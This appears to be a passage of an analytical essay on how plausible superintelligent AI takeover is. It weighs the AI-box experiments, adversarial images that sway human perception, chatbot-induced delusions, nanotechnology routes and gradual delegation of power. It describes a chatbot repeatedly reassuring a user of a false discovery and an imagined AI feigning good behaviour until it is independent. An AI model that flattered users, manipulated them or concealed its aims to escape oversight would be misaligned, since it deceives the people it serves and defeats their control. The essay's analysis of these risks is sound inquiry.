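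Yudkowsky played the AI in March and July 2002, promising the gatekeepers $10 and $20 if they held out, but both released him. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he reports that he played three more games after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped playing.

Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and even that range is unreliable because Yudkowsky chose the gatekeepers rather than sampling them at random. No dangerous AI is released when a gatekeeper gives in, so the gatekeeper risks little except money and pride. The rules also let one person decide alone and forbid that person to leave, whereas a laboratory could require several people to agree. Very few prisoners talk their way out of prison, although many are clever and persuasive.

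Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that nobody could read them and say "I wouldn't have been convinced by that". That worry is fair, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from judging whether the same approach would work on someone guarding a real system. He says he used no special trick, and calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Some readers suspected that the players had colluded. His two expensive defeats count against this, since someone faking the results would be unlikely to include them. A later account, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, adds little, because the two players live together and had not announced the game in advance.

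If the reports are honest, a few people who could not imagine being persuaded were persuaded. That is a good reason to distrust certainty like Caplan's, but it is very little evidence about what would happen to a typical person with something real to lose.

### A broadcast that caused seizures

Security researchers distinguish between crashing a program and taking control of it. Many faults let an attacker crash a program, but far fewer let the attacker run their own instructions. The brain has faults of the first kind. On 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television included several seconds of red and blue flashes, alternating about 12 times a second. Ambulances took 685 viewers to hospital, most of them children, and some had seizures.

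The broadcast shows that an image can bypass a viewer's judgement and have a violent effect. But fewer than one in a thousand of the millions watching went to hospital. The flashes also made people ill rather than making them do anything in particular, and no one knows of a flashing pattern that would make a viewer get up and unlock a door. Japanese broadcasters soon adopted limits on flashing images, which made a repeat much less likely.

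### Pictures designed to mislead

Researchers have had more success choosing the effect in experiments with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a neural network misidentify them. A few carefully chosen pixel changes can make a network label a school bus an ostrich, although people still see a bus. For years most researchers assumed that such changes did not affect human vision.

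Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this on 38 people. They designed each alteration to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to the networks that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. Participants saw a picture for about a fifteenth of a second, then had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". In some trials neither label was right. When shown an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, people chose "dog" more than half the time. The bias was clear only when they answered quickly, and with unlimited time people could generally see what the picture showed.

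Later experiments removed the time limit. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which omelette looked more like a cat. The smallest alterations changed each pixel by at most 2 of its 255 brightness levels. At that level, people chose the version predicted by the networks 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A neural network not used to design the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time.

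The effect is real, and the researchers could choose its direction, but it is tiny. Combining effects this weak doesn't give control of a person either. If a plan needed ten separate two-way choices to go the right way, and each had a 52% chance of doing so, the plan would succeed about once in 690 attempts, compared with once in 1,024 by chance. Veerabadran and colleagues are more concerned about large populations, where a small bias can be reliable on average. They suggest that a politician's photograph could be made to look more trustworthy, but they tested only categories such as cats and clocks.

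The finding also depends on how researchers set up the test. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that people's agreement with networks was weak, varied a lot between participants and images, and fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for details such as which labels people could choose from.

Better models of vision produce much larger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered pictures of animals using networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Such networks respond to images more as people do. The researchers showed each picture for a fifth of a second and asked people to pick one of nine categories. About 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal, whereas alterations designed with an ordinary network had almost no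 effect. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong category, people picked it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Showing the pictures for up to four times as long made little difference.

This jump supports the warning against judging a superintelligence by the first weak demonstrations. However, the experiment changed what people reported seeing, and a person can still decide how to act on what they see. Many of the answers were also reasonable, because the altered dog now had visible features of a crab or a bird.

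In a study of macaque monkeys, researchers aimed at the activity of particular groups of neurons. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, proceeded in three steps:

1. On the first day they recorded how about ten sites in a monkey's visual cortex responded to ordinary photographs.
2. Overnight they fitted a computer model to those sites and used it to design small changes to new photographs.
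3. On the second day they showed the monkey the altered photographs and recorded again.

One site that normally fired between 54 and 294 times a second averaged 514 when the researchers targeted it, while its neighbours changed little. Across their more general tests, the intended change was about two and a half times as large as the unintended ones.

The images reached the brain only through the eyes, but designing them required electrodes inside the monkey's head. The researchers also used their model to look for one fixed alteration that would work on any photograph, but it predicted no overall effect, so each photograph needed its own changes. The study is impressive evidence both that images can drive chosen neurons and that doing so requires measurements of the individual brain. The electrodes were in an area that recognises objects, so the study does not show whether the same method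 could change a monkey's decisions.

### Delusions after long conversations

The strongest known effects of AI on individuals have come from ordinary chat. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, asked ChatGPT a question about the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to it and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with world-changing uses. The New York Times, which obtained the transcript, reported that he asked more than fifty times whether the discovery was real, and that ChatGPT kept reassuring him that it was. He gave up the belief after Google's chatbot told him it was almost certainly false.

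Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford (2026) studied nearly 400,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. In longer conversations, the chatbots were much more likely to describe themselves as conscious or to declare romantic interest. These replies may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have drawn them out. Because the researchers chose people who reported harm, the study describes how these conversations go but can't show how common they are.

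OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of its 800 million users. But roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, several times the rate OpenAI estimated, so the figure doesn't show that chatbots caused the symptoms. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) used AI to sort 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users tended to rate conversations more favourably when this risk was higher, so a company that trained its AI only to please people could make the problem worse.

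These cases belong at the level of devotion. The effects on some people were far larger than anything in the persuasion experiments, and Brooks reportedly had no history of mental illness. But no one chose what the users would come to believe. The chatbots mostly agreed with hopes and suspicions the users already had, which is easier than convincing people of something they don't want to believe. An advocate of Yudkowsky's view can fairly reply that a system trying to produce a particular belief would do better than one that produced delusions by accident. How much better is unknown, and nobody is going to run the experiment because it would be unethical.

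### What control would require

To steer a particular person towards a particular act, an AI would need a model of how that person reacts, feedback on each attempt, the chance to try again, and the person's continued attention. The macaque experiment had all of these, since the researchers could measure the monkey's brain activity and bring the animal back the next day. Brooks's conversations had a version of them too, because he told the chatbot what he thought of each reply and kept returning.

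Someone determined to resist can withhold most of this by ending the conversation. So it is much easier to see how an AI could deepen its influence over a willing listener than how it could override an unwilling one. The AI-box rules remove the easiest defence by forcing the gatekeeper to stay. In practice, that defence works only if people want to end the conversation, and many now consult AI systems for hours a day because they find them useful.

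Attackers can't practise on a brain as they can on software. People who break into a phone can usually buy the same model, attack it thousands of times in private and restart it after every failure. A method that works on their copy will probably work on millions of others. Nobody can copy a brain, and even a perfect copy might soon stop matching the original if the relevant parts of the brain are chaotic. Each brain also has its own wiring and memories, so words that move one person may have no effect on another. A failed attempt may make the target suspicious, and the target can warn other people.

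Advocates reply that brains are alike in many ways, which is why the same optical illusions and confidence tricks work on so many people. The image experiments also show that an attacker can practise on a substitute, because alterations designed on neural networks still affected human viewers. A superintelligence could build far better substitutes from the huge amount people write about themselves, and an AI with millions of users could see which approaches worked. An attacker would need to predict a person's choices, which may be much simpler than predicting every neuron.

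These replies are good where there is plenty of data. An AI can learn from millions of conversations what makes people agree, buy things or keep talking. But it would have hardly any examples of people betraying their deepest commitments after a chat, so it would have to extrapolate from ordinary behaviour to this rare behaviour. A simulation of a person could pass every available test and still wrongly predict whether that person would betray such a commitment.

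Advocates also point out that the AI may not care who gives in. If each person it approaches has a chance *p* of doing what it wants, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person had a one in a thousand chance of helping, an AI that approached 1,000 people would have a 63% chance of finding at least one helper, and one that approached 5,000 would have a 99% chance. Approaching many people is no use if the AI needs one particular guard or official, but it is a powerful advantage if any of thousands of people would do.

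Approaching so many people makes secrecy harder. If one in a hundred would report the approach, the chance that none of 1,000 people did so would be about 1 in 23,000. An AI could reduce that risk by asking for things that seem harmless, such as filling an ordinary laboratory order. It would then have no commitment to overcome in the person, and would need only the kind of persuasion that salespeople use.

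## How much depends on any one scenario?

An AI that could get what it needed through ordinary requests would not have to hack anyone's brain. Advocates often say that nanotechnology is likewise only an illustration, and that a superintelligence would find another route to power if nanotechnology proved infeasible. Critics answer that advocates should lose some credibility if they switch routes whenever someone challenges one. Readers of titotal's investigation of nanobots argued about this at length, mostly through stories about a ship.

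### The sinking ship

The argument began when one commenter said that an AI wouldn't need diamond-like machines, because highly engineered bacteria could do the job. A critic objected to the switch and asked readers to imagine that Alice warns ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. Bob, an expert on steel and thermodynamics, explains why the boilers are safe. Alice replies that the ship will sink anyway, because it will hit a sandbar. The critic accepted that Alice could still be right, but thought her listeners should now believe her somewhat less, particularly if she had founded the group spreading the warning.

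A defender answered that Alice had always expected a saboteur to sink the ship, and that she mentioned boilers only because people kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship. The critic replied that if Alice always gave the same answer, learning that a saboteur couldn't blow up the boilers would still be some evidence that the saboteur was less dangerous.

Another reply turned the saboteur into MacGyver, the television hero who escapes danger by improvising gadgets from whatever he can find. In this parody of Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", Alice lists 43 reasons for expecting MacGyver to sink the ship and gives blowing up the boilers as a lower bound on what he could do. Bob objects that MacGyver would still have to get past a second guard. The commenter said that Bob's objection made an explosion less likely but did not measurably change the chance of the ship sinking, which stayed at 56.4%.

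The critic then asked what would happen if MacGyver's believers proposed their ten clearest ways to sink the ship and all ten failed. The critic argued that this should lower anyone's confidence, so a single failure should lower it a little. The defender replied with a chess analogy: if an amateur predicts ten moves by which a master will win, then tries them and loses, nobody thinks less of the master.

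The chess reply relies on the master's record of winning. A superintelligence has no such record, so more of the evidence has to come from the examples people give.

Two named commenters disagreed in much the same way. Jessica Wen, who had studied materials science, wanted similar investigations of other scenarios and said she would be surprised if nanobots were the only threat that engineering problems made very unlikely. Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, thought she had drawn the wrong conclusion. He said the failure of an amateur's first guess about how to build nanotechnology was "very little evidence" about what a million superintelligences could build in a year. He argued that people in the nineteenth century could not have explained how most twentieth-century inventions would work, but some could have predicted heavier-than-air flight.

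### How far one failure should move a belief

Probability theory supports the critic on the direction of the change, but its size depends on how strongly the original claim had predicted the route that failed. Call the claim *H*: a superintelligence could easily gain decisive power. Call the feasibility of a named route, such as diamond-like nanomachines, *R*. By the same rule as for the rival theories of gravity, learning that the route is infeasible multiplies the odds on *H* by

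(1 − P(R if H is true)) / (1 − P(R if H is false))

Suppose someone gives *H* a 50% probability, which is odds of 1 to 1. They think the route has a 0.5 chance of being feasible if *H* is true and a 0.1 chance if it is false. If they then learn that the route is infeasible, the odds fall to 0.5/0.9, or 5 to 9, which is a probability of about 36%. If they had given the route only a 0.2 chance under *H*, the odds would fall to 0.8/0.9, which is a probability of about 47%.

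| Chance that the route is feasible if the claim is true | Belief in the claim after the route fails |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 10% |

In the first row, the route is just as likely to be feasible whether the claim is true or false, so learning that it fails gives no evidence about the claim. The MacGyver commenter has to assume something very close to that. To stay within a tenth of a percentage point of 56.4% after the boiler plan fails, someone who gives the plan a 10% chance if MacGyver can't easily sink ships has to give it less than a 10.4% chance if he can. That is a strange thing to believe about an example chosen because it seemed so clearly within his powers.

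The commenter's better defence is that Bob's objection did not show the plan to be infeasible. An argument that only makes a route less likely to work should reduce belief in the claim by less. In the example where belief falls from 50% to 36%, the route initially had a 30% overall chance of being feasible. If an expert's objection halves that to 15%, belief in the claim falls only to about 43%. titotal's investigation is an argument of this kind, since it found serious obstacles to building with diamond but did not prove them insurmountable.

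Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of "some sort of super powerful nanofactory-like thing" and only a 5% chance that it would be made of diamond-like material. Kokotajlo called these figures wild guesses, but if they are right, even a proof that diamond was useless would not lower the 50% much below 47%. titotal put the chance that self-copying diamond machinery is possible at between 0 and 10%. titotal was more than 95% sure that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria could exist if any material were allowed, but had no idea how much more impressive. Neither was relying on diamond, so they disagreed mostly about speed and secrecy.

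There is more reason to discount Yudkowsky's earlier views. In 1999 he guessed that ordinary human research would produce molecular nanotechnology by 2010. This failed forecast is evidence against his judgement about nanotechnology in particular. It is weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence could gain power, because he could have been far too optimistic about one technology and still be right that some technology would be enough.

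It is also unclear who has changed the mechanism. Alice is one person, but many people worry about AI, and they never agreed on a scenario. Barnett and colleagues complain that they have "no standard argument to respond to" and no text that unites the people they want to answer. If a critic refutes one writer's scenario and then hears a different one from someone else, that doesn't show that anyone switched. However, one commenter complained that Yudkowsky says nanotechnology isn't essential to his argument but turns to it in every example he gives when pressed.

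### Illustration of what?

The general claim that a superintelligence would somehow win does not depend on nanotechnology, which is only an illustration of it. But "AGI Ruin" also describes the AI becoming independent of human infrastructure and everyone dying at the same moment without warning. One commenter argued that this version does depend on nanotechnology, because self-copying machinery would let an AI make its own computers without mines, chip factories or shipping. An AI that needed those would have to build them where people could see, or take over existing ones.

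Learning that nanotechnology takes decades of laboratory work should greatly lower the estimated chance that a superintelligence gains power unnoticed within a few weeks, but only slightly lower the estimated chance that it gains power at all.

Another commenter, who had followed the research on diamond since the 1990s and watched it peter out, considered a scenario in which robot factories were the easiest route. The AI would have every reason to behave well while people built the factories. It would befriend everyone and tell investors and governments how much money they could make. People would learn what it really wanted only once the factories could run without them. The commenter thought that a weakly superhuman AI with no better tools might give people two or three chances to correct its aims, whereas Yudkowsky expects only one. The scenario is still frightening, but governments would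 have time to inspect the factories.

### Long stories and long lists

A detailed story tends to feel more probable than it is, as the forecasters who were asked about an invasion of Poland showed. But sceptics who reject such stories one at a time can make the opposite mistake. Suppose there are 20 routes to power, each with a 5% chance of being open to a superintelligence. A sceptic who calls each of them unlikely will be right every time. But if the routes are independent, the chance that at least one is open is

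1 − 0.95²⁰

which is about 64%.

Whether routes are independent matters enormously. Imagine that all 20 depend on the same assumption, that a superintelligence can do years of research quickly with hardly any experiments. Give that assumption a 20% chance of being true, and give each route a 25% chance of being open if it is. Each route still has a 5% chance on its own, but the chance that at least one is open is now

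0.2 × (1 − 0.75²⁰)

or just under 20%, because if the assumption is false, all 20 fail together.

Adding 20 more routes of the same kind would raise that figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. One route with a 5% chance of working that needs no laboratory research, such as getting rich by trading, would raise it by about four points. The number of different assumptions behind a list of scenarios therefore matters more than the list's length. Fast versions of diamond machines, protein machines and engineered microbes, for example, all need biology or chemistry to work nearly the first time. Switching from diamond to proteins or microbes answers an objection about the chemistry of diamond, but not the objection that experiments take time, although biologists have far more data to start from.

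Dependence also limits what a sceptic can conclude from failures. Suppose each of the ten ways to sink the ship had a 0.2 chance of working if MacGyver was as dangerous as claimed, and 0.1 if he wasn't. Ten independent failures would reduce a 50% belief that he was that dangerous to about 24%. If all ten failed because of one locked door, they would count for little more than one failure, and the belief would stay close to 50%.

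Sceptics see human extinction as the end of a long chain of events, any one of which might not happen. Advocates such as Yudkowsky sometimes argue that human survival is what requires the long chain, since people would have to find a way to align the AI, apply it correctly and stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Both can be right about different stages. An AI that can try again after each failure needs only one plan to work, but if people would shut it down after its first failed attempt, every step of its first plan has to succeed.

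Another difficulty is that some proposed routes are kept secret. When one commenter said it was too dangerous to explain which engineered bacteria would be dangerous, another joked that he knew how to stop any such bacteria but could not reveal that either. His point is fair, because readers cannot update on an argument that nobody will state. There are still good reasons to keep some biological details private, and a third commenter suggested that both sides could choose a sceptic with relevant expertise to examine them in confidence.

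### Money, software and delegated authority

Many people who worry about AI don't think it would need a scientific breakthrough to be dangerous. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) distinguishes a scenario in which superhuman AI rapidly destroys humanity from one in which it gradually comes to control the future by accumulating power and resources. Nanotechnology matters mainly to the rapid scenario.

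Grace doubts that greater intelligence would be enough for either. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, an advantage that falls far short of dominance. Humans also owe much of their power to cooperation and to knowledge inherited from earlier generations, so a machine could be cleverer than any individual and still be weaker than humanity.

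The comparison with elephants is not strong evidence, since an elephant would gain nothing by ruling gnats. The figures on earnings are better evidence, but they compare people who all have one body and think at about the same speed. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI, and those copies can cooperate and read what earlier generations wrote. Grace's point about cooperation is therefore strongest against a single AI acting alone. It does not show how large an advantage AI would need.

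People who expect the gradual version reply that AI doesn't need to overpower anyone, because people will hand it power. A business might let an AI write its software, then run its servers, and later manage its accounts and hire staff. Each step would save money, and competitors would feel pressure to follow. After some years, AI systems could hold a large share of the world's money, computer access and authority to give orders without having invented any new technology. One commenter on titotal's post thought that arguments about nanotechnology were mostly unimportant because weaker AI systems would already have made humans obsolete by the time an extremely powerful superintelligence existed.

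This reply describes a different route, which avoids the chemistry and most of the waiting for experiments. It also gives up much of the original claim, because people delegate power over years, at least some of them can see it happening, and they can take the power back for a while, although that becomes harder once no one remembers how to do the work.

The gradual route makes its own assumptions, including that the AI systems would work together against people. In the exchange with Kokotajlo, titotal doubted that a million superintelligences would cooperate, because they would probably have different goals and some would betray the plan in return for human help. Kokotajlo had also imagined an obedient nation of human servants, and titotal expected some of them to warn others. titotal asked why the AI systems would need nanotechnology if they could prevent such warnings by controlling people's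 minds.

Nearly every route also assumes that the AI wants power. Grace describes a future in which some AI systems try to make Walmart profitable. They plan and forecast as a good manager would, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because nothing in their design leads them to look for such extreme methods. If most advanced AI turned out like that, a long list of feasible routes to power would matter much less. It would still matter if there were exceptions, or if people deliberately told an AI to seek power.

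### What strangeness is worth

Some people reject the nanotechnology scenario because it sounds ridiculous, without examining the arguments for it. The philosopher Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the movement that includes many AI safety researchers, cited Yudkowsky's phrase "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss the danger from AI and called it "patently ridiculous". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the same phrase as an example of a future technology that feels unreal but might still happen.

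The phrase is an odd basis for judging the idea. titotal traced it to a tweet from September 2021 and found no scientific paper that used it. titotal thought it was unwise to invent a phrase that sounds like an established term, because people who look it up and find nothing will assume that the author is making things up. But the idea is much older. Yudkowsky had described a very similar scenario, without the bacteria, about a decade before titotal wrote, and Drexler's warning about self-copying machines is older still.

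In November 2023, Yudkowsky joined the discussion and wrote that he had mostly switched to "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to build diamond mechanically. The new wording sounds less odd but doesn't describe how to build the machine, so anyone who found the scenario absurd under the old name and reasonable under the new one was reacting to the vocabulary.

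A claim's strangeness is some evidence against it, since false claims about the future probably sound strange more often than true ones. Suppose 90% of false claims about distant technology sound absurd at first, and 60% of true ones do. If a claim had a 10% chance of being true before anyone considered how it sounded, sounding absurd would lower that to about 7%. This reduction is far too small to justify calling the claim impossible. If the 10% came from a reference class of wild-sounding proposals, it already allows for the strangeness, and lowering it again would count the same evidence twice.

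How much weight to give the sense that a scenario is strange depends on who has it. Philip Moriarty, who had lost many experiments to molecules sticking to his microscope, told titotal that "marauding swarms of nanobots won't be with us anytime soon". His reaction is based on years of experience with the relevant atoms, and he could give reasons for it. Someone who laughs at the word "nanobots" but has never worked with molecules may be reacting mostly to films.

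Carlsmith's 2023 essay "Predictable updating about AI risk" offers a way to check whether a feeling of unreality is distorting a probability. A consistent person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance of an AI takeover because the subject feels like science fiction. They also think there is a 50% chance that within a few years they will see AI running laboratories and companies. Seeing that would raise their estimate to 30%, and not seeing it would lower their estimate to 4%. The average of 30% and 4% is 17%, so the 5% is too low by their own reckoning. The check works only if they trust their future judgement, because people can get used to a false idea by hearing it often.
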